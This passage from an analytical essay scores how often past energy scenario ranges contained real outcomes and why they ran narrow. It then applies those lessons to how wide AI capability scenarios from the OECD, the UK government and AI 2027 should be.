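outcome − projection = (rerun − projection) + (outcome − rerun).

If the imaginary agency projected 120 TWh, the rerun gives 115 and the country used 108, changes in policy account for 5 TWh of the 12 TWh gap. The other 7 come from the model or its other inputs. Morgan's slides quote a similar proposal by Janetos and colleagues, who want modellers to compare old results with outcomes. The aim is to separate what is hard to project, such as the collapse of the Soviet economy, from what should be easier, such as the effect of prices on energy demand.

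Model error and policy change can't always be separated cleanly, because a development the model missed can lead to the change in policy. If panel prices fall faster than modeled, governments can afford to support more panels. The extra panels then count as an effect of policy in the rerun, although the original mistake was about cost.

Without a rerun, a scorer can look for the same organisation's forecasts that did not assume fixed policy. The IEA's market forecasts for renewable power are one example, and they were also too low.

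When a scenario's assumptions don't hold, an outcome inside its range is also weaker evidence for the scenario. IS92 and SRES left out new climate policies, but governments have since adopted some. Emissions would presumably have been higher without those policies, though nobody can directly observe by how much, so part of the scenarios' success comes from comparing a world without new policies to one that had them.

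Even a correct conditional projection can leave readers unprepared. If an agency expects the law to change but publishes only cases in which it does not, every case may be right given its assumption, yet the set omits the futures the agency considers most likely. That omission is a failure if the agency offers the set as a guide to uncertainty in future demand, but not if it offers the set only as a baseline for measuring the effect of new laws.

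### Successes claimed after a hit

People who don't count missed outcomes against scenarios often still cite successful ones. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) credit one of Shell's early scenarios with anticipating the tripling of oil prices in 1973. Both also co-wrote Chermack and colleagues' article, which recommends scenario planning as a way to manage uncertainty without prediction. Craig and colleagues, who leave accuracy off their list of uses, wrote in 2002 that a 1990 scenario about Middle Eastern terrorism seemed "remarkably prescient".

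It is fair to point out a hit, but anyone who treats it as evidence has to treat a miss as evidence too. Suppose that ranges from teams with foresight contain the outcome 80% of the time, that ranges from other teams contain it 50% of the time, and that a reader thinks there is an even chance that a given team has foresight. A hit then raises the reader's confidence in the team from 50% to 62%, and a miss lowers it to 29%. A reader who counts only the hits will eventually trust any team that publishes often enough.

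How much an outcome should change a reader's view of a scenario team depends on how easily the team could have been right by luck. A claim that one of thirty storylines came true should barely change it, while the result for a numerical range that the team committed to in advance should change it more. The British government committed to such a range in its 1995 energy projections, so nobody can excuse the miss by saying that the projections only explored possibilities.

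## Where the ranges held, where they failed, and why

The table shows one range from each of the eight cases. The last column compares each outcome with the end of its range that was proportionally closer.

| Variable | Horizon | Range | Outcome | Result | Outcome against the nearest edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primary energy use in 2000 | 21 to 30 years | From about the outcome to at least 168 EJ | 103–105 EJ | Borderline, at the bottom | About 1.0 times the bottom |
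| 18 quantities in the Annual Energy Outlook | About 1 to 8 years | Lowest to highest side case | 13.7% of outcomes inside | Mostly misses, in both directions | No single ratio |
| World solar additions in 2025 | 7 years | About 90–200 GW | 634 GW | Miss, above | 3.2 times the top |
| Growth in global carbon dioxide emissions, 2000 to 2018 (SRES) | 18 years | 22–56% | 41–49% | Hit | 0.90 to 0.95 times the top |
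| UK final energy demand in 2022 | 13 to 22 years | From about 116 to over 147 Mtoe | 116 Mtoe | Borderline, at the bottom | About 1.0 times the bottom |
| US gas price at the well in 2015 | 10 years | $3.81–4.27 | Below $2.60 | Miss, below | Under 0.7 times the bottom |
| US data-centre electricity use in 2011 | 4 years | 32–107 TWh | About 68 TWh | Hit | 0.64 times the top |
| Oil price after the 1973 embargo (Shell) | 1 year | Up to $6.15 a barrel | $11 | Miss, above | 1.8 times the top |

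(The SRES range is 40% to 110% growth between 2000 and 2030, scaled back here to 2018 at a constant rate. The outcome differs between inventories, and the ratio compares levels of emissions, not growth.)

If the borderline results count as hits, there are four hits and four misses. But the UK result depends on a goal-seeking scenario, and the data-centre result depends on scenarios that were partly goal-seeking. Without those two results, there are at most two hits. The choice of variable matters just as much. Using emissions outside the OECD would turn the emissions row into a miss, and using US oil production in the later outlooks would turn the gas row into a hit. The table is therefore useful for finding patterns, but not for estimating how often energy scenarios are right.

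### Four patterns and their exceptions

Projections were often more accurate for totals than for their parts. Global emissions stayed inside the SRES range, although emissions inside and outside the OECD both left their own ranges. The IEA was about right on total energy demand but missed solar by a wide margin. However, American forecasters got a total wrong for 2000, and British scenarios were less accurate on total demand than on inland transport.

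A formula helps to explain the difference. Suppose a total has n equal parts, the error in each part has a standard deviation of s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

error in the total = s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n].

If a total has four parts, each with a 10% error, the error in the total is 5% when the errors are uncorrelated, 9.6% when their correlation is 0.9, and 3.2% when it is −0.2. EIA's errors for the four groups of energy users resemble the strongly correlated case, while its errors for power-station fuels are closer to the negative case. A total is safer to project than its parts only when the errors in the parts have different causes or offset each other.

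Forecasters also tended to underestimate fast-growing technologies, including solar, wind and shale gas. However, nobody knows in advance which technologies will grow fast. If forecasters project growth of 10% a year for every new technology, and actual rates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the forecasts are right on average but too low for every technology that grows by more than 15% a year. Among the technologies that forecasters expected to grow fast, forecasts for nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen were mostly too high. Solar is still good evidence of a real bias, because the IEA kept projecting flat additions after years of rapid growth.

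Projections of established energy use were often too high. Schweizer's *Link Fellowship Report* cites the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's finding that past long-term forecasts of US energy demand averaged nearly 75% above actual demand. In a post that Skeptical Science republished, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler plots the coal power projections EIA has made each year since 2008. The 2008 projection showed coal power rising, but actual coal power began to fall immediately. Dessler adds that long-term errors are usually in the same direction.

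That is truer of one variable over time than of energy in general. American electricity demand grew faster than forecast in the 1990s and again after 2022, and emissions outside the OECD grew faster than in any SRES scenario. Most of the overestimates were for rich countries where growth was slowing, while the clearest underestimate was for countries that were industrialising quickly. Forecasters who extend recent growth would be expected to make both errors, so the pattern probably has more to do with extrapolation than with energy demand.

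Many misses also followed changes that no scenario had included, such as the collapse in the cost of shale gas. Trutnevyte and colleagues distinguish parametric uncertainty, about the values of numbers in a model, from structural uncertainty, about how the system works. Of their twelve British exercises, only the 2002 Energy Review varied something structural, namely how the country was governed. The others varied only quantities such as growth rates and fuel prices, and nearly all of them used smooth paths. The exception was a 1994 exercise that included sudden shocks to oil and gas prices.

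Leaving a change out of the scenarios doesn't always cause a miss, though. Trutnevyte and colleagues find that the combined British range contained total demand even though the scenarios missed much of what drove it. Global emissions stayed inside the SRES range although those scenarios left out new climate policy. Shell's planners did vary the size of an oil price jump but still missed because their largest jump was too small. Hindsight is also a problem, because every scenario set leaves something out and an analyst who looks for an omitted cause after a miss will nearly always find one.

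In California, by contrast, the demand forecasts would have scored well, but the state still had a power crisis in 2000 and 2001. Craig and colleagues report that the California Energy Commission's forecasts since 1988 had mostly been within 5% of the actual peak and were generally too high, although many people blamed the commission after the power cuts for failing to anticipate growth in demand. The crisis came from a dry winter in the Northwest, growing demand in neighbouring states, simultaneous shutdowns of power plants, and market rules that suppliers could exploit. Virtually no one had expected these to coincide.

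### Why ranges come out narrow

One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and move too little away from it. The British government's 1978 energy paper contained a single forecast, though it claimed to cover "a wide range of possible futures" (quoted by Trutnevyte and colleagues). EIA builds its side cases around a reference case, and American utilities took more than a decade to bring their growth forecasts down. Craig and colleagues note that other analysts use EIA's projections as the baseline for their own work, so an anchor can also spread between organisations. This evidence is circumstantial, because a modeller who changes one input at a time for clarity will get a narrow range even without psychological bias.

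The evidence for overconfidence in expert judgement is more direct, because researchers have asked experts for ranges with stated probabilities and then checked them. Morgan's *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* summarizes 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions. The studies measure a "surprise index", the share of true values that fall outside ranges people were 98% certain contained them. The index should be 2% if the ranges are well calibrated, but Morgan concludes that people's ranges are almost always too narrow.

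*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside intervals that experts had given a 75% chance of containing them. If the errors had been normal and centred on the forecasts, the intervals would have had to be at least 1.7 times as wide to contain 75% of outcomes. People without expertise were even more overconfident, including those who scored in the top quarter on a test of numeracy. The experts gave only four intervals, all about the same pandemic, so a single surprise could have produced several misses. But the pandemic was worse than most of them expected, and experts' intervals were also too narrow for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which was milder than experts had predicted.

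Experts aren't always overconfident. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* tested experts in three African countries on questions with known answers. Each expert's calibration score was roughly the probability of doing that badly by chance if their stated probabilities were sound. Every score was below 0.05, even though the experts had been trained beforehand. In an earlier American study conducted in person, a large proportion of the experts were well calibrated.

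These experiments concern stated probabilities, which scenario ranges don't have. Overconfidence can still affect scenarios through the choice of high and low inputs, such as EIA's closely spaced cases for economic growth.

Committees may narrow the ranges further. Morgan compares the IPCC's consensus judgements with his own interviews of individual climate scientists and suggests that the consensus range is often tighter. In the foodborne disease study, by contrast, a weighted combination of the experts' answers was well calibrated in all three countries. The two results are compatible because a formula can preserve disagreement between experts that a group tends to remove when it has to agree on one answer.

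Morgan and David Keith argue that vivid storylines can crowd out other possibilities. Morgan also quotes Larry Gregory, a proponent of scenarios, who sees it as an advantage that they can raise people's expectation of an event and help a forecast gain acceptance. That supports the claim that stories change what people believe, but it doesn't show that storylines narrow published ranges. The table gives some reason to doubt that they do, since the SRES scenarios have elaborate storylines and contained the outcome, while EIA's side cases have hardly any story and mostly missed.

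A storyline can even widen a range if its authors intend it to. Craig and colleagues describe a set of scenarios called Seven Tomorrows, whose authors included an implausible future in which a preacher in the American West converts the country to a simpler way of life. The authors included it because they knew that events they couldn't plausibly foresee might upset their other scenarios.

Scenarios that share a model or its inputs can't differ much, however many there are. Craig and colleagues describe an example from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, nearly reproduced the results of a multi-year, multimillion-dollar study using a hand calculator and some of the study's main input assumptions. He concluded that the study's projections of energy supply were opinion. Shared models and inputs are the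 best supported of the causes discussed here, because their effect follows from how modellers build sets of scenarios and doesn't depend on assumptions about what the modellers were thinking.

The organisations that pay for scenarios also influence what counts as reasonable. Participants from five fields told Gharde and colleagues this at the British workshop in February 2026. One recalled that government departments had brought their own framing to the early studies. Others said their colleagues treated existing habits as neutral and any departure from them, such as less flying, as political. Even the Tyndall team, which didn't have to find the cheapest option, took a 60% cut in emissions as its starting point.

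The agreement between fields is weaker evidence than it appears, because the participants had just watched the reviewers present their findings. The 2002 Energy Review is a counter-example, since it was the one British exercise that varied governance, and the Performance and Innovation Unit, which wrote it, worked for the government. Most scenarios also had too little offshore wind, even though it suited existing industry and had government support.

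Governments can also narrow the discussion by choosing which finished study to promote. In 1977 the Carter administration declassified most of a CIA study that supported its energy plan and publicized the study heavily. Craig and colleagues write that the CIA's analysts had no idea their work would be used this way. A month later an international workshop's report appeared, but the president never cited it.

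### The case against a general law

Researchers mostly study scenarios that someone already finds interesting, which is the strongest reason to doubt a general law of range-narrowing. Koomey and colleagues complain that forecasters rarely look back at their own work, so outsiders decide which old scenarios get studied, and a large miss makes a more interesting article than a success. Suppose 30 of 100 scenario sets missed, and researchers examined half of the misses but only a tenth of the hits. They would publish 15 studies of misses and 7 of hits, and a reader would conclude that 68% of sets miss.

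Trutnevyte and colleagues report that more than 40 British energy models existed by 1980, but that government bodies and energy companies kept many of the results private. For the period after 1985, they found over a hundred relevant publications and analysed only the influential national exercises. Influential scenarios may be narrower than others if government departments prefer results close to official thinking, but they may also be better if influence brings money and skilled staff.

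Selecting cases can also favour hits, as in Shell's anniversary history. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on famous cases. Kaack and colleagues scored a nearly unbroken run of outlooks and found that very few outcomes fell inside the ranges, while Pedersen and colleagues scored all four generations of emissions scenarios and found that outcomes mostly did. This suggests that the width of ranges varies widely between publishers.

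Some misses came from ranges that were wide but in the wrong place. Forecasts of US energy use in 2000, for example, differed enormously, but nearly all were too high. A single outcome can't show whether a range is too narrow or misplaced, and EIA's outlooks probably had both problems. Many of its projections erred in the same direction for years, but Morgan reported in his 2015 slides that Kaack's early results cast doubt on a systematic bias, as did her team's later test of bias corrections.

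Psychology gives a reason to expect narrow ranges to persist. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked people how confident they were in their answers, then revealed the correct answers and asked how surprised they were. More confident people were more surprised by their mistakes, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers measured confidence by the width of people's intervals. Someone who isn't particularly surprised when the truth falls outside a narrow interval has little reason to widen the next one. However, the finding concerns individuals in experiments, and an agency that publishes its errors every few years, as EIA does, has better feedback.

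The tests also overlap, which makes the record look longer than it is. Successive editions of one outlook overlap, and so do the rows of the table, half of which concern the United States. The shale boom affected both the gas price and the outlook's 18 quantities, the 2008 recession lowered energy demand in both the United States and Britain, and the oil shocks of the 1970s connect Shell's scenarios with the forecasts for 2000.

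Comparisons over short periods have misled people in both directions. In June 2008, Donner (2008) described a widespread belief that emissions in all the climate models' scenarios were too low. The EIA had just projected that global emissions from fossil fuels would rise 51% by 2030. That projection fell within the SRES range, whether counted from 2000, 2008 or any year in between. The fast growth that worried people ended about four years later.

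### What an unselected sample would need

To estimate fairly how often scenario ranges contain the outcome, researchers would need to list the scenario sets before checking how any of them turned out. The list might include every national or global energy set that a government, company or research group published between 1990 and 2010. Unpublished sets are harder to include, but leaving them out would probably make these organisations' record look better than it was, if they are less willing to release old work that looks foolish.

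The researchers would also have to fix their scoring rules in advance, including the variables, the years, and whether goal-seeking scenarios count. Otherwise they could make each choice in the table above to suit the story they preferred. They would need the original data and definitions to avoid mistaking changes in accounting for forecasting errors. For each set, they would record the width of the range and the number of scenarios, since both affect how often outcomes fall outside it.

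The sample would have to be large. Even if the eight rows of the table were independent and unselected, four hits out of eight would be consistent with true coverage anywhere from 16% to 84%, at 95% confidence. With 80 hits in 100 independent sets, the uncertainty would shrink to about eight percentage points either way. Sets that share a model, a publisher or a major shock would have to count for less, so reaching the equivalent of 100 independent sets could take several hundred. The sample would also have to cover several decades and countries, because a period with one oil crisis or one recession provides only one test of whether scenario writers allow for such events.

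## How wide a set of AI scenarios should be

Governments already plan with scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI), so they have to choose a range long before anyone assembles an unselected sample of old energy scenarios. Some AI scenario writers have borrowed directly from energy scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, from a new "AI winter" (a collapse in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion. The think tank says it took inspiration from Shell's 2025 scenarios and from the SSPs, the newest emissions scenarios. Both are imperfect guides to how wide a range should be, because Shell publishes only two or three scenarios at a time and every SSP baseline overestimated growth in income per person.

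### What the current sets cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. The countries at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, asked for the series, and more than 100 experts contributed. A summary page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives a range of outcomes to 2030 that starts with a slowdown or plateau. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the scenarios and forecasts draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

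Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote the OECD's scenarios. They describe four, call all of them plausible and assign no probabilities. To make the scenarios concrete, they project the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems can complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Task length stood at 137 minutes at the start of the projection and had been doubling about every seven months. (They also print 217 minutes in one place, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.)

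| Scenario | Assumption about doubling | Task length in mid-2030 | Doublings from 137 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 1 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | About 4 |
| Progress Continues | Every seven months | 24 days | 8 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | More than 8 |

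Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so each day counts as 24 hours. Twenty-four such days are 576 hours, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks, although their text says that AI in Progress Continues does tasks that take a person about a month. They give no figures above one month because they think the measure is no longer useful beyond that point, so the range has no numerical upper limit.

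The timing of the fast scenario depends heavily on its assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30% acceleration, in 2034 with 3%, and by 2037 with none.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, has five scenarios based on three paths for AI capability. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks on the slowest path, matches most people at most tasks on the middle path, and beats experts at virtually all tasks on the fastest. Capability rises on every path, so no scenario covers a stall. The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the British government, because departments are supposed to test their own policies against them. In all five, neither regulation nor a public backlash prevents firms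 from adopting AI.

The office lists continued gains in capability first among its key findings, but warns readers not to treat the findings as predictions. If every scenario in a set shares a feature, that may only be because the authors held it constant.

Users can narrow a set further. When Britain's health department adapted the five scenarios, it treated high AI capability as given and kept only the three on the middle and fast paths. Its planners were more interested in how the health system would use advanced AI than in whether it would exist. That is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but nobody in the exercise tested a health strategy against AI that turns out less capable than expected.

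If the scenarios and the outcome were exchangeable draws, the outcome would fall outside the range of the OECD's four scenarios 40% of the time and outside the range of the three British capability paths half the time. Both sets are deliberately spread out, which should lower those odds. However, the sets offer little independent support for each other. Hobbs is among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British set, the Safety Report's writing team contributed to the OECD paper, and the fastest scenarios in the OECD and British sets describe robots in almost the same words.

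### A short and mixed record

Median forecasts, single storylines and ranges need to be scored separately, because only a range can contain an outcome. The best data on medians come from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
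|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

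Three median forecasts were clearly too low, two were too high and two were close. The most interesting error was in revenue, which grew about 4.8 times, while many respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. The respondents were not pessimistic about AI, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts would imply a 12% chance of that if the three events were independent, but they are related, and three events are too few to test calibration.

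Individual forecasters have also been much too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* cites one who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. No OpenAI model did.

An older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, failed mainly because of one assumption. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at 200%. Cotra had said she was least sure of this assumption.

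AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the best-documented single storyline. It follows AI progress month by month to the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the overall timing was close to the lead author's median when they started writing. He also accepts that so much detail makes a story less likely to come true.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in its own storyline. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and mostly came true. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the story, but its market value reached $500 billion in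 October instead of June. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the expected pace by the curve the team first published, which contained an error, and at 104% by the curve its model actually implied.

At 65% of the pace, the takeoff to superintelligence that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. A moderate error in pace can therefore move the end of the story by two and a half years, a large shift for anyone using it to set a deadline.

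No one can score the ranges for 2030 yet, but the best AI systems have already passed the bottom of one. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that these systems could complete 12-hour software tasks by February 2026. That is three times the length that the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario gives for mid-2030. The OECD published the scenario that same month, using evidence up to October 2025. METR updated its test tasks between those dates, which may explain part of the jump. Progress could still stall, but it would now stall at a higher level, so the lowest part of the range can no longer happen unless the best systems get worse.

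### Ways to widen a set

For the Annual Energy Outlook, intervals built from past forecast errors performed better than side cases, but they require a long series of old forecasts, which does not exist for AI. A modeller can instead use past variation in the quantity being forecast. Hobbs and colleagues list doubling times for seven kinds of task, ranging from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars, with software at 7 months. Because these figures show variation between tasks rather than over time, they give only a rough idea of how much the doubling time for software could change. They do show that doubling times far from seven months are not unusual.

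Another way to set a range is to estimate how low and how high demand could plausibly go. Schweizer and Morgan (2016) do this in *Bounding US electricity demand in 2050*, which criticizes past energy forecasts as overconfident. They split demand into business-as-usual demand and new demand from responding to climate change, such as electric transport. Then they combine low or high economic growth with modest or substantial improvements in energy intensity. Their estimates for 2050 range from 3,100 to 17,000 TWh. Starting from 2025 consumption, the low end is a fall of about 1.2% a year and the high end is growth of 5.7% a year. The range is wide because they combine the inputs, which EIA mostly avoids.

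The same kind of argument works for some inputs to AI. The power used for the largest training runs has grown 2.3 times a year, and Hobbs and colleagues quote an estimate that a single run could draw about 6 GW by 2030. If that growth continued, a little over five years later one run would need 477 GW, as much power as the United States uses on average. Growth in power use therefore has to slow by about 2035. But this doesn't limit capability, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of computation. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

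Another approach is to start from an extreme outcome and work out how it could have happened. For example, Hobbs and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI might be no more capable in 2030 than in 2026: investors withdraw, training stops producing gains outside mathematics and coding, or governments restrict development. They give a precedent for each scenario. Passenger aircraft got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially for two decades. Anchoring should affect people less when they have to explain an extreme, because they can't just move a central estimate up or down a little.

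For its original 2023 set, the British team combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The extremes were meant to widen the range of futures, but the vote may have partly narrowed it again, because experts can easily pass over a future they find hard to believe.

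A team can also include a scenario from someone who rejects its model. The range in the older British energy exercises was wide because the organisations disagreed. Epoch AI describes a similar disagreement in AI between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark tests reveal about progress towards it. A team that measures progress by test results would be unlikely to write a scenario from Erdil's side, in which AI might pass every test on schedule while most jobs hardly change.

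If a whole new scenario is too much work, planners can add shocks to the ones they have. The Government Office for Science suggests adding policy failures, trends that stop and unexpected events. In one of its examples, the big technology companies fall behind and fail to catch up.

### What a wider range does to the numbers

Suppose a planner in February 2026 has to prepare for the next 24 months, starting from METR's task length of 12 hours. If task length doubles every d months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(24/d) over that period.

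| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256 times | 3,072 hours |
| 4 months | 64 times | 768 hours |
| 7 months | 11 times | 129 hours |
| 12 months | 4 times | 48 hours |

A range of doubling times from 4 to 7 months looks fairly cautious, and its highest result is about six times its lowest. Widening the range to 3 to 12 months makes the highest result 64 times the lowest. Because doubling time is in the exponent, a planner who varies it by what feels like a modest amount changes the projected outcome a lot.

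The recent past gives some support for the wider range of doubling times. The Government Office for Science reports that task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling every 3.1 months, although the same publication gives the trend as one doubling about every seven months. Doubling times of 4 to 7 months would have produced a 10- to 54-fold increase over that period, well below the reported growth. Doubling times of 3 to 12 months would have produced a 4- to 203-fold increase, which narrowly includes it. This is a single comparison between two rough figures, and a different starting month would give a different rate. The wider range also leaves out a stall, which would need its own scenario.

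### Measuring the horizon in doublings

AI may change as much in two years, a short horizon for an energy outlook, as solar power did in ten. Annual solar additions doubled 3.7 times between 2015 and 2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it doubles 3.4 times in two years. This suggests measuring horizons in doublings rather than years when using the errors in past energy scenarios to decide how wide AI scenarios should be. This is an inference from the energy cases, and nobody appears to have tested it.

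| Quantity and period | Projected doublings | Actual doublings | Actual divided by projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US energy use, 1972 to 2000 (Dupree and West) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Global carbon dioxide emissions, 2000 to 2018 (SRES range) | 0.3–0.6 | 0.5–0.6 | Inside the range |
| World solar additions, 2018 to 2025 (IEA's most ambitious scenario) | At most 1.0 | 2.7 | At least 2.7 |
| Revenue of three AI companies, 2025 (median forecast) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

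Measured this way, the error in AI revenue after one year was smaller than the solar error after seven years, but of the same kind. If AI progress over 24 months differed from the seven-month trend by as much as US energy use or solar differed from their projections, task length would grow by a factor of 2 to about 600. This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses two of the worst energy errors, one in each direction.

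Counting in doublings is less convincing for errors about how governments and investors will react than for errors about the technology, because elections, recessions and wars don't become more frequent when the technology moves faster.

### How much the energy record can say about AI

If forecasters' ranges were too narrow even for energy, which changes slowly, there is little reason to trust narrow ranges for AI, where a company can release a better model within months. The difference in speed is a stronger objection to assuming that AI forecasts will err in the same direction as energy forecasts. Rich countries' energy demand was lower than forecast because growth slowed and efficiency improved, and neither helps predict whether AI forecasts will be too high or too low.

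The lack of history is a more serious problem. A year of survey results can't show how forecast errors grow with the horizon, and the measures don't last. Hobbs and colleagues stop using task length after one month, and the AI Futures Project expects it to become harder to measure as systems improve. Developers may stop using an AI benchmark long before researchers have ten years of forecast errors for it.

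A range from 4 to 256 times is too wide for some decisions, such as how many chips a company should order for next year, but for others the extra width changes what a sensible person does. Suppose a regulator wants rules in place before AI can complete software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, which gives the regulator 15 to 27 months if the doubling time is 4 to 7 months, and 11 to 46 months if it is 3 to 12 months. If the rules take a year to write, the narrower range leaves at least three months to spare, while the wider one means starting immediately and writing rules that do little harm if the threshold is nearly four years away.

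A set can also give both ranges with rough odds, for example an even chance of a doubling time between 4 and 7 months and a 90% chance of one between 3 and 12 months. These odds are invented, since neither the OECD nor the British set gives any.

We can't derive a factor for widening AI ranges from the energy record. EIA's side cases contained 13.7% of outcomes. If its errors had been normal and centred on the reference case, the ranges would have needed to be about 7.4 times as wide to contain 80%. The pandemic experts' intervals needed to be at least 1.7 times as wide, and the SRES range for global emissions needed no widening. An AI team could cite a precedent for any of these factors.

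The record better supports making the range somewhat wider and looking for assumptions that no scenario varies. EIA's cases missed the shale boom because they all used nearly the same value for one cost, and multiplying the small differences between its technology cases would not have suggested looking for the boom. The OECD's four main scenarios keep the relative speed at which different abilities improve roughly as it is now, and only the variants relax this. No scenario in the British set has a government or an angry public stop firms from adopting AI. Widening the range of doubling times would not change either assumption.
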